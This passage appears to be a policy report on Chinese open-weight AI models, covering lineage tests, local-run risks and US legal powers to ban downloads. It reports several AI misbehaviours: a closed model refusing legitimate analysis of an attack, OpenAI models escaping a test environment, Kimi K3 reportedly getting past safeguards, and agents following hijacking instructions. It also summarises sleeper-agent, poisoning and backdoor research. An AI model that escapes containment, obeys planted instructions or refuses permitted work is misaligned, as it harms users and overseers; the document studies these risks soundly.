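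*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested this on twelve pairs of models. A cutoff score of 0.725 correctly separated the six pairs from the same family from the six mixed pairs. The researchers caution that this doesn't validate the cutoff, because they developed it on the same pairs. One pair of Qwen3 models scored from 0.67 to 1.0 on repeated runs, so a single run could have wrongly classified them as unrelated.

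Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence of whether one model descends from another. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that removes the patterns training tends to produce in any model of a similar design, then compares what is left. On small test models, including versions of GPT-2, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized descendants from distilled and unrelated models. It also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 models into three relatives and seven non-relatives.

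A rule based on inherited weights would need this distinction. But the method requires both sets of weights and compatible designs, so a customer couldn't use it on Composer 2 or any other model whose maker keeps the weights private. The score is also symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first.

When researchers can see only a model's answers, they have to infer its origin from those answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 models with a baseline from unrelated models. When their test identified a model as derived from another, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The largest model they tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than R1 or Kimi K2.5. If derived models were rarer in a government's inventory than in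 the study, a larger share of the test's positive results would be false.

Bruckner tested much larger commercial models with a cheaper method, and the whole survey cost less than $35. He asked 165 hosted models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100 or a favorite color, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time when asked for a number in English, while Llama 3.3 favored 53. Bruckner sampled most prompts 30 times per model and measured how much the models' answer patterns differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.

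The results are good enough to raise questions about a model but not to settle them:

- Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbor was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.
- The method found six of the eight DeepSeek models, but fewer than half of the models it placed in the DeepSeek family had that label.
- In checks of whether a model was the one its seller claimed, the error rate was 7.3%. This is the rate at the cutoff where the test rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones.

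Some of the apparent mistakes may be real discoveries. Cogito v2.1 was closest to three DeepSeek models, which fits its documented origin, although Bruckner doesn't seem to have labeled it as part of the DeepSeek family.

Bruckner's most striking result is that Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, was indistinguishable by his measure from an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The distance between the two models' answers was 0.141, and the typical distance between two halves of a single model's answers was 0.140. Bruckner presents such findings as statistical deviations, not accusations. The test can't show how Writer made its model, but a buyer who had to avoid Qwen would have good reason to ask the company.

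A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. In *Forty Questions* (2026), another study that used one-word answers, a service advertised as Kimi K2.5 gave answers like those of the older Kimi K2. The seller might have substituted the older model or only turned off K2.5's reasoning, and the test couldn't distinguish these explanations. Another service, advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to be running a different laboratory's model.

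Working out a whole family tree is harder still. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* doesn't need the weights, but it needs the probabilities a model assigns to chosen text, which many commercial services don't provide. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers tested models with the examples used to fine-tune them, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

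A laboratory that makes its own derivative models can avoid most of this work by recording the exact base file and which model generated each part of the training data. Someone who downloads a stranger's merged model usually has no such record. For work on a Pentagon contract, starting again from a base with a documented origin would be safer than relying on a fingerprint test.

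## How dangerous are Chinese weights when no data leaves the machine?

Running Chinese weights locally removes the risk that governments cite most often, because no prompts reach China, but other risks remain. The files may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. The developer may have trained the model to misbehave when a certain cue appears in its input. The model may give biased answers or write insecure code, even if nobody intended that. Users may also find it easy to get the model to help with harmful work, or outsiders may find it easy to hijack. A laboratory can't tell whether a model is dangerous to run just from knowing that it descends from Qwen or DeepSeek.

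How much each risk matters depends on what the model can access. A model used as an office assistant to read email and edit software has broad access. In a sealed experiment, the model runs on a machine with no internet connection and no confidential data, and researchers study its output but never put it to use.

| Risk | Office assistant on a local server | Sealed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the files | Could steal data or spread across the network | Could ruin the machine or the results, but can't send anything out |
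| Hidden behavior in the weights | Could sabotage software or leak files when the cue appears | Could distort the results |
| Biased or insecure output | Harms anyone who trusts the answers or runs the code | Affects the results, and may be what the researchers are studying |
| Weak resistance to misuse or hijacking | An attacker can plant instructions in an email the model reads | No outsider's text arrives, and only the researchers could misuse the model |

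Many laboratories run models in setups that are only partly isolated. An experiment isn't isolated if its model can browse the web, and an agent may find ways around the restrictions. Gao and Huang (2026), in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, write that in August 2026 Reuters reported a security firm's allegation that Kimi K3 could reach information outside its test environment after getting past safeguards. If the allegation is true, it is a reason to isolate any capable agent, wherever it comes from.

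### Files that run code

Weights are only numbers, so the malware risk comes from the file format and any code shipped with them. Pickle, an older format for saving models, lets a file include code that runs when the file is opened. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their main models in safetensors, a format that holds only the numbers and a short description of them. Some models also come with the developer's own loading code, which researchers can read before they agree to run it.

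The risk of malware has little to do with the developer's nationality. A merged model from an anonymous account is more likely to contain malware than Alibaba's own copy of Qwen, whether the merge is built on Qwen or Llama. The Homeland Security order warned that DeepSeek's models may contain malware, but no one seems to have publicly reported any in DeepSeek's official weights.

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

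The most cited evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST released in September 2025, describes tests of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks with three closed American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4) and one with open weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

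CAISI tested the models for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository, and an agent that reads them while working for its user may follow them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, so the rates could be 1% for the American models and 12% for R1-0528, or 5% and 60%.

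CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test of political content, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

A local copy of R1 has the same weaknesses, but they matter less in some kinds of research. Hijacking requires the model to read an attacker's text, so it threatens an agent that reads incoming email far more than a model that answers a fixed list of questions. Jailbreaking requires a user who wants the harmful answer. In a safety laboratory, that user is usually a researcher studying how jailbreaks work, who may even find it convenient that the model resists them poorly.

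CAISI's later findings are less uniform. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak. Yet CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.) CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that K3 helped develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, without objecting or being blocked by its safeguards.

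Much of the later testing measures how useful a model would be to a hacker:

- CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an American model released about four months earlier.
- Britain's AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.
- Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, according to CAISI. That was above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models.

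Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the controls, because of the model's hacking ability. This ability mainly endangers other people's computers. A university that runs GLM-5.3 on an isolated server adds almost nothing to that danger, since criminals can download the same weights.

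Chinese critics see a political purpose in the testing. Gao and Huang quote a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that calls publishing "risk reports" a typical way to scare companies off Chinese models. They also cite Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote in July that every agency should issue soft law that creates fear, uncertainty and doubt. Politics did shape CAISI's agenda. President Trump directed it to evaluate Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But that doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Chinese testers have found problems too. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two high risk and nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's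 *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

The best evidence about insecure output comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers ran R1's raw weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers. The results therefore apply directly to local use.

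The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added short, irrelevant descriptions of the customer to the instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 descriptions and five repetitions, each model received 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also scored.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no added description. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points, or 68 flawed programs out of 250 compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike reports that several of the effects were statistically significant, including those for mentions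 of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A few of the 121 descriptions could differ by that much through chance, but chance alone would not be expected to favor subjects that Beijing censors.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a full plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. Because the researchers used no outside filter, the refusal must come from the weights.

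In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. It built a working site with password accounts and an administrator's page, but did not add the check that keeps strangers out. When they repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, while a similar site for a football fan club had milder ones.

The researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. They suggest that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. In studies of emergent misalignment, training a model on bad advice in one area similarly affects its behavior in others. The researchers did not test this possible explanation, which would require experiments on the weights.

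The effect matters a good deal to a group that uses R1 as a coding assistant for a human rights project, but not to a study that never mentions these subjects and never runs R1's code. Switching to a distilled model doesn't remove the problem, because the smaller Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers often showed stronger bias than R1. But such a model lied much less than R1 in Casademunt and colleagues' tests, so distillation may transfer some behaviors more than others.

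Fine-tuning may not remove political bias either. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Swedish-funded study tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese base models, and found none completely free of Chinese content controls. Non-Chinese models can show this kind of bias too. Uren (2025) covered the CrowdStrike test in a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, under a headline describing both DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok as toeing "the party line".

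### Behavior planted on purpose

A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately trains into a model and appears only in response to a cue. Researchers have built such models to show that this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models at Anthropic to write flawed code when the prompt contained a particular cue and safe code otherwise. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke bad behavior taught some of them to hide the backdoor better.

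Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple one with a few hundred poisoned documents, and a larger model with more training data didn't need many more. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, so the result may not hold for subtler behavior in models as large as R1. Still, an outsider could try to corrupt an American model through the web pages it's trained on.

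Researchers can detect backdoors fairly well when they know roughly what to look for. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) showed that probes trained on the *Sleeper Agents* models could predict with very high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. But MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that a backdoor planted in the laboratory may be easier to detect than one that arises some other way.

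Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. This is evidence that auditors need more than prompt access. The result is only partly reassuring about Chinese models, because Alibaba and DeepSeek publish weights but not their training data.

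Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberately planted backdoor in a released Chinese model. The political censorship is deliberate, but anyone can find it by asking about Tiananmen Square. The code flaws that CrowdStrike found somewhat resemble a backdoor because an irrelevant cue makes the code worse, but the company doubts that DeepSeek intended them. According to Gao and Huang, Axios reported in July 2026 that officials were discussing a push to highlight "potential backdoors" in Chinese models. If those officials had unclassified proof of a backdoor, they would presumably have cited it.

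The lack of a publicly reported backdoor is only modestly reassuring. An enormous number of cues could trigger one, and few people have looked for backdoors in models as large as R1 or Kimi K3.

### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning about Chinese AI companies. The NSA's notice gives its title as "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". The warning is about distillation, though it could easily be mistaken for one about Chinese weights. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory at length and mentions no flaw or backdoor in any Chinese model.

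The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of taking billions of tokens of output from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. They describe fraudulent accounts, resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts designed to extract a model's private reasoning. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

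SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of R1 and V3 and targeted models that include GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the first R1, so its output can only have helped with later versions. The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that awareness is a weaker claim than direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

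The advisory is therefore evidence about how the companies behave, and a government may reasonably trust a supplier less if it uses fake accounts. But it provides little evidence about whether Qwen is safe to run. It also complicates some research, because if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, as the agencies allege, a behavior that K3 shares with Claude may have come from Claude. Researchers shouldn't then count the two models as independent evidence that language models in general develop that behavior.

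### The House committees' fifth finding

The fifth finding of the House committees' November 2026 report is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the evidence from roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages.

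Part of that evidence is independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, as CrowdStrike also found. This finding supports the committees' point about ordinary evaluations, because a standard coding test doesn't mention Tibet and would have missed the effect.

The rest concerns misuse, above all the hacking ability of Zhipu's newest model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee report that the model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after someone stripped its safeguards for an estimated $4,400. Their foreword adds that in late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

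These findings are serious, but they concern what criminals can do with public weights. A rule that stops an American laboratory from running GLM-5.3 wouldn't have protected the Korean banks. The public report has a classified annex, so the committees may know of dangers they can't describe.

### The missing comparison with American open weights

A test can show that Chinese origin makes a model more dangerous only if it compares the model with an American one of similar ability whose weights are also public. Most of the evidence comes from comparing Chinese open models with closed American models, which also differ from them in ability.

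| Evidence | Compared with | What it shows about US open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek's security | Four US models, including gpt-oss | Nothing separate in the published summary |
| CrowdStrike on R1's code | Two Western open-weight models, unnamed | They almost never refused to write code for Falun Gong; no figures on how political words affected their code |
| UK and US institutes on Kimi K3's cyber ability | Leading US models and GLM-5.2 | Nothing about their safeguards |
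| Anthropic on GLM-5.3's safeguards | Claude models, which are closed | Nothing |
| House committees on stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards | No comparison reported | Nothing |
| CAICT on 15 Chinese models | No US models reported | Nothing |

CrowdStrike comes closest to the right comparison, and its refusal result does seem to reflect Chinese censorship. The $4,400 figure is much weaker evidence about Chinese models in particular. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights for less than $200. The Llama model was much smaller, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but safety training can clearly be removed from American models too once their weights are published.

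The agent hijacking result most needs a proper comparison. If gpt-oss resisted hijacking nearly as well as GPT-5, DeepSeek's training would be the likely problem, and a laboratory building an agent would have good reason to choose gpt-oss. If gpt-oss did almost as badly as R1, the main lesson would be to protect any agent built on open weights.

### The case for a ban, and the reply

The best argument for banning the weights is that testing can't rule out a backdoor, even if none has been found. A test shows only how a model behaves on the prompts in the test, so a model trained to misbehave on a hidden cue can pass every time. Chinese law obliges companies to support intelligence work, and a developer that wanted to plant a backdoor would have millions of users. A government may decide that a cheaper model isn't worth the risk, especially where an agent can change software or open confidential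 files.

An essay in Just Security that favors restrictions argues that backdoors can be measured, as can weak resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, and that no Chinese model would come close to passing a good set of standards. But it would apply those standards to every model, "American or foreign". If backdoors can be measured, testing models from every developer makes more sense than banning them by nationality, though the case for a ban based on the developer is stronger if the tests don't work.

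The reply is that nobody can rule out hidden behavior in any large model, including one from Meta or OpenAI. Outsiders can introduce it by poisoning training data, and developers can introduce it by accident. The auditing experiment also suggests that searching for it requires access to the weights, so a ban that covers researchers would leave fewer people able to find a backdoor in R1.

This reply is right about research but weaker for government offices. American and Chinese models are equally opaque, but their makers face different pressures, and an agency doesn't have to trust every supplier equally. It could keep R1 out of its payroll system and still let its scientists examine the model on an isolated machine, since the concern about undetectable behavior is a reason to do both.

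A sealed experiment needs one more precaution if the group plans to publish its model. A fine-tuned version of Qwen may still contain hidden behavior from the original, and other people may connect that model to their email.

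## Could the US government forbid a private researcher to download the weights?

Congress probably could, if it wrote the law carefully and gave a security reason that the courts accepted. The existing powers of the president and the Commerce Department are a weaker basis for a ban, and the Entity List doesn't restrict downloads. No court seems to have ruled on these questions for published weights.

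The table considers a researcher who takes no federal money, works on a private machine and wants to download Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

| Power | What it regulates | Does downloading a free, published file count? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new statute | Whatever Congress specifies | Yes, if the text covers it | First Amendment |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | Probably | Exemption for informational materials |
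| Commerce's power over foreign information technology | Risky technology from foreign adversaries | Probably | The same exemption |
| Entity List | Exports to a listed company | No | It controls what Americans send, not what they receive |

### A new statute

The closest precedent is TikTok. A 2024 law banned distribution of the app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it, and President Trump moved to delay enforcement on the first day of his second term (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Supreme Court had already rejected the companies' free speech claim in a ruling that Collins lists in *Eight free expression cases pending on SCOTUS docket*. The law penalized app stores and hosting companies, not people with TikTok on their phones. Congress could similarly forbid Hugging Face and cloud companies from distributing Qwen without punishing anyone who has a copy. Senator Hawley's bill would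 instead penalize anyone who imports the model.

The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the TikTok law burdened speech, and upheld it because the app gave China a way to collect data on about 170 million American users. That reason doesn't apply to a researcher who runs GLM-5.3 locally, because doing so sends Zhipu no data. To forbid the download, Congress would need another reason, such as the risk of a backdoor or of cyberattacks.

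Courts usually defer to Congress on national security, but the security case for a ban would be weaker because no backdoor has been publicly documented and the same file is easy to download abroad. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open weights.

### Emergency economic powers

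The president could act without Congress under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions. He would first have to declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. He could then prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest", and the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lists importing, acquiring, holding and using among them. An order could therefore cover a copy of Kimi K3 already on a researcher's disk, which Hawley's import ban apparently would not.

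A free file probably counts as such property, because Moonshot keeps some rights under its license and the Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, reads "interest" very broadly. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Since the download is free, the first figure would apply.

The main obstacle is an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. Under it, the president may not regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials", commercial or not, in any format. The examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. The list is not exhaustive, and it mentions neither software nor AI models.

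A researcher could argue that weights are information, since they are a list of numbers that the developer calculated from text and published for anyone to copy. The government could reply that the exemption's examples are mostly things people read, watch or listen to, while a model is a tool that performs tasks. It could add that if every digital file were exempt, the president couldn't block imports of malware.

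In 2020, two federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to use this law against TikTok, largely because of the exemption. The rulings were preliminary and concerned an app for sharing videos and messages, so another judge could decide that the exemption doesn't cover a file of weights.

The exemption has traditionally covered what Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "preexisting" materials. GLM-5.3's published weights meet that condition, but a custom model that a laboratory paid Zhipu to train might not.

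In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law doesn't authorize tariffs. The ruling probably wouldn't help the researcher much. The law doesn't mention tariffs, but it expressly lets the president prohibit "importation".

### Commerce's power over foreign technology

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019 under the emergency law, lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using information technology from foreign adversaries, including China, if the technology poses an undue risk. The order covers software and depends on who designed, developed or supplied it, so downloading GLM-5.3 from an American site probably wouldn't avoid a ban.

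In 2024, the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. It didn't penalize customers who kept using the software. A ban on Chinese models could follow the same pattern and apply to the companies that distribute the weights.

Kaspersky's software had deep access to its customers' computers and received regular updates from the company. A file of weights in a sealed experiment gets neither, so the department would have to rely more on the possibility of hidden behavior. Because the order rests on the emergency law, that law's exemption for informational materials should limit the order too.

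Commerce officials have considered restricting Chinese open models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes draft rules that would have used supply-chain powers to do so. The proposal failed after some officials objected out of concern for innovation, but several opponents of stricter controls have since left the administration.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests another route, in which American companies that accuse Chinese developers of copying their models could ask the International Trade Commission, which handles unfair imports, to exclude the infringing products. This probably wouldn't stop downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet.

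### What the Entity List means for Zhipu's models

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and several affiliates to the Entity List on January 16, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The department's stated reason, according to the copy of the rule on FR Tracker, is that they advance China's military modernization through AI research. By default, the department refuses licenses to send them anything covered by the export rules.

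Downloading GLM-5.3 transfers a file from the listed firm, not to it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases" from the listed firm. ChinaTechNews is therefore wrong that a listing would effectively block Americans from accessing a Chinese laboratory's technology without a license.

American companies use Zhipu's models. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. According to Just Security, a closed American model refused to analyze the attack because it misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, eighteen months after the US government added Zhipu to the Entity List.

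BIS does advise caution, saying that dealings "of any nature" with a listed company carry a "red flag". When someone buys from such a company, BIS's main concern is that the company may have received American goods without a license. That concern has little to do with weights that Zhipu made and released for free.

Sending something back to Zhipu is riskier. BIS requires a license when a listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end user of an item covered by the export rules. But those rules generally don't cover "published" software and technology. The eCFR's *Published* includes material on a public website if there are no restrictions on passing it on. Whether a researcher needs a license may therefore depend on how they share the material:

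- **Code:** A researcher can usually post a fix for Zhipu's software in a public repository. The Linux Foundation relies on the same exclusion for open-source projects, though encryption software has extra conditions. Emailing unpublished code to a Zhipu engineer could require a license.
- **Bug reports:** A public report is generally fine. A private one could be an export if it includes unpublished technical details, such as the code for a new jailbreak. A short complaint that the model gives wrong answers probably isn't.
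- **Fine-tuned weights:** Uploading them for anyone to download publishes them. Sending them only to Zhipu could require a license.
- **Prompts:** Pasting unpublished source code into Zhipu's hosted service sends it to a listed company, while pasting it into a local copy of GLM doesn't.

University researchers may have another protection. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) excludes software and technology that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exclusion may cover a group that warns Zhipu about a flaw a month before publishing a paper on it, but it wouldn't obviously cover a company that plans to keep its findings secret.

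It isn't settled whether the export rules classify weights as "software" or "technology", but the exclusion for published material covers both, so a public upload should be safe either way. A January 2025 rule controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it exempted open ones. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

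Even the administration's new, broader reading of export law doesn't make an American's download of a Chinese model an export, because it concerns foreigners' access to American technology. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreigners, even those inside the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", because users of a hosted model never receive its weights.

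### Are weights speech?

If weights count as speech, the First Amendment limits all of these powers. The main cases come from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

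The court later withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and it never issued another. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could likewise accept that weights are speech and still uphold a ban on downloading them.

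*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the best case that weights are a tool. *Bernstein* protected source code because people read it, and the appeals court expressly left out object code, the version that a computer runs. Weights are more like object code, because they are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and people mostly use them to make a machine do something.

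Rozenshtein also answers the argument that weights deserve protection because people can learn from them. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though taking it apart is a good way to learn how it works. Salib argues that even a model's answers aren't fully protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. He would give the answers the weaker protection that applies when the government regulates listening or loudspeakers.

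The best argument against such a ban is that the researcher has a right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold (2026) relies on this right in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, and adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws aimed at large language models.

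The argument about editorial choices is of little help to Zhipu, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The argument could help an American who fine-tunes GLM and publishes the result. For someone who only wants to download GLM, the right to receive information is more useful.

Rozenshtein's argument seems strong for most users but weaker for safety researchers. He accepts that people may have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't simply ban a video game, but he argues that most people use closed models or cloud services and don't need the weights. A researcher who wants to swap attention heads in Qwen does need them. He also says that nobody can understand weights without running them or doing "sophisticated computational analysis", which is what interpretability researchers do. A court might still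 decide that weights are a tool rather than speech, even if a few experts can read them, or it might protect research while leaving the ban in place for everyone else.

The government's reasons would also matter. A ban based on hacking or backdoors would be easier to defend than one based on models repeating Beijing's narratives, which would target ideas. Courts almost always strike down laws that target ideas, so the State Department's July 2026 complaint about Chinese models' political bias could help someone who challenged a ban.

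No court seems to have decided whether weights are speech, whether they are "informational materials", or whether Americans have a right to receive them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) considers the speech question unclear, but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections.

### The government's own machines and money

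The government has much more freedom to set terms for its own devices and purchases. Like any employer, it can choose the software on its computers. It can also refuse to buy products built on R1 and tell contractors which tools they may use on government work. Section 1532 and the Homeland Security order rely on this freedom, so a ruling that weights are speech probably wouldn't overturn either.

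Grants are a partial exception. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what a funded program includes but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside it. If the National Science Foundation barred the use of Qwen in an experiment it paid for, courts would probably uphold the condition. If it barred the universities it funds from running Qwen anywhere, they would have a better case, provided that weights are speech. The Energy Department's reported rule on funded equipment falls between these examples, because it may cover private work on a server that the department paid for.

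### Deterrence without a ban

A warning can reduce the use of Chinese models without forbidding it. If an intelligence agency tells universities that Chinese weights may contain backdoors, a university's lawyer has no way to check this and may get the blame if something goes wrong. Refusing permission has almost no downside for the lawyer, so the researcher may lose access to Qwen even though using it remains legal.

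In July 2026, the administration reportedly preferred discouraging the use of Chinese models to banning them. ChinaTechNews describes a plan to do this through purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List and publicity about security flaws. A person familiar with the plan told Axios that it was meant to be "slower and more durable" than a ban. Just Security reports that officials also suggested warning letters from financial regulators and appearances before hostile congressional committees.

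The soft law (official guidance without binding force) that Dean Ball wrote about that month would work the same way. In another post from mid-2026, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball wanted test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is constitutionally protected expression.

Such test cases would work better against a ban than against the soft law he described. Someone who faces a penalty for downloading Qwen can ask a court to block the ban. A warning usually has no direct legal effect, so a researcher whose university overreacts to it may have no one to sue. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may urge private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it. If a regulator threatened to punish Hugging Face unless it removed Qwen, the company might have a case, again assuming that weights are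 speech.

A disclosure duty, like the one officials were considering in November, could work similarly. The emergency law may already authorize one, because it lets the president require "any person" to report on property in which a foreigner has an interest. That could include a university with Qwen on its servers. The university could object that the exemption for informational materials forbids indirect regulation too.

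Disclosure duties can also raise First Amendment problems. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points to California's law as an early test. Courts generally accept a duty to state plain facts, such as which model a company uses, more readily than a duty to express an opinion.

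## What do the restrictions cost safety research, and what do they protect?

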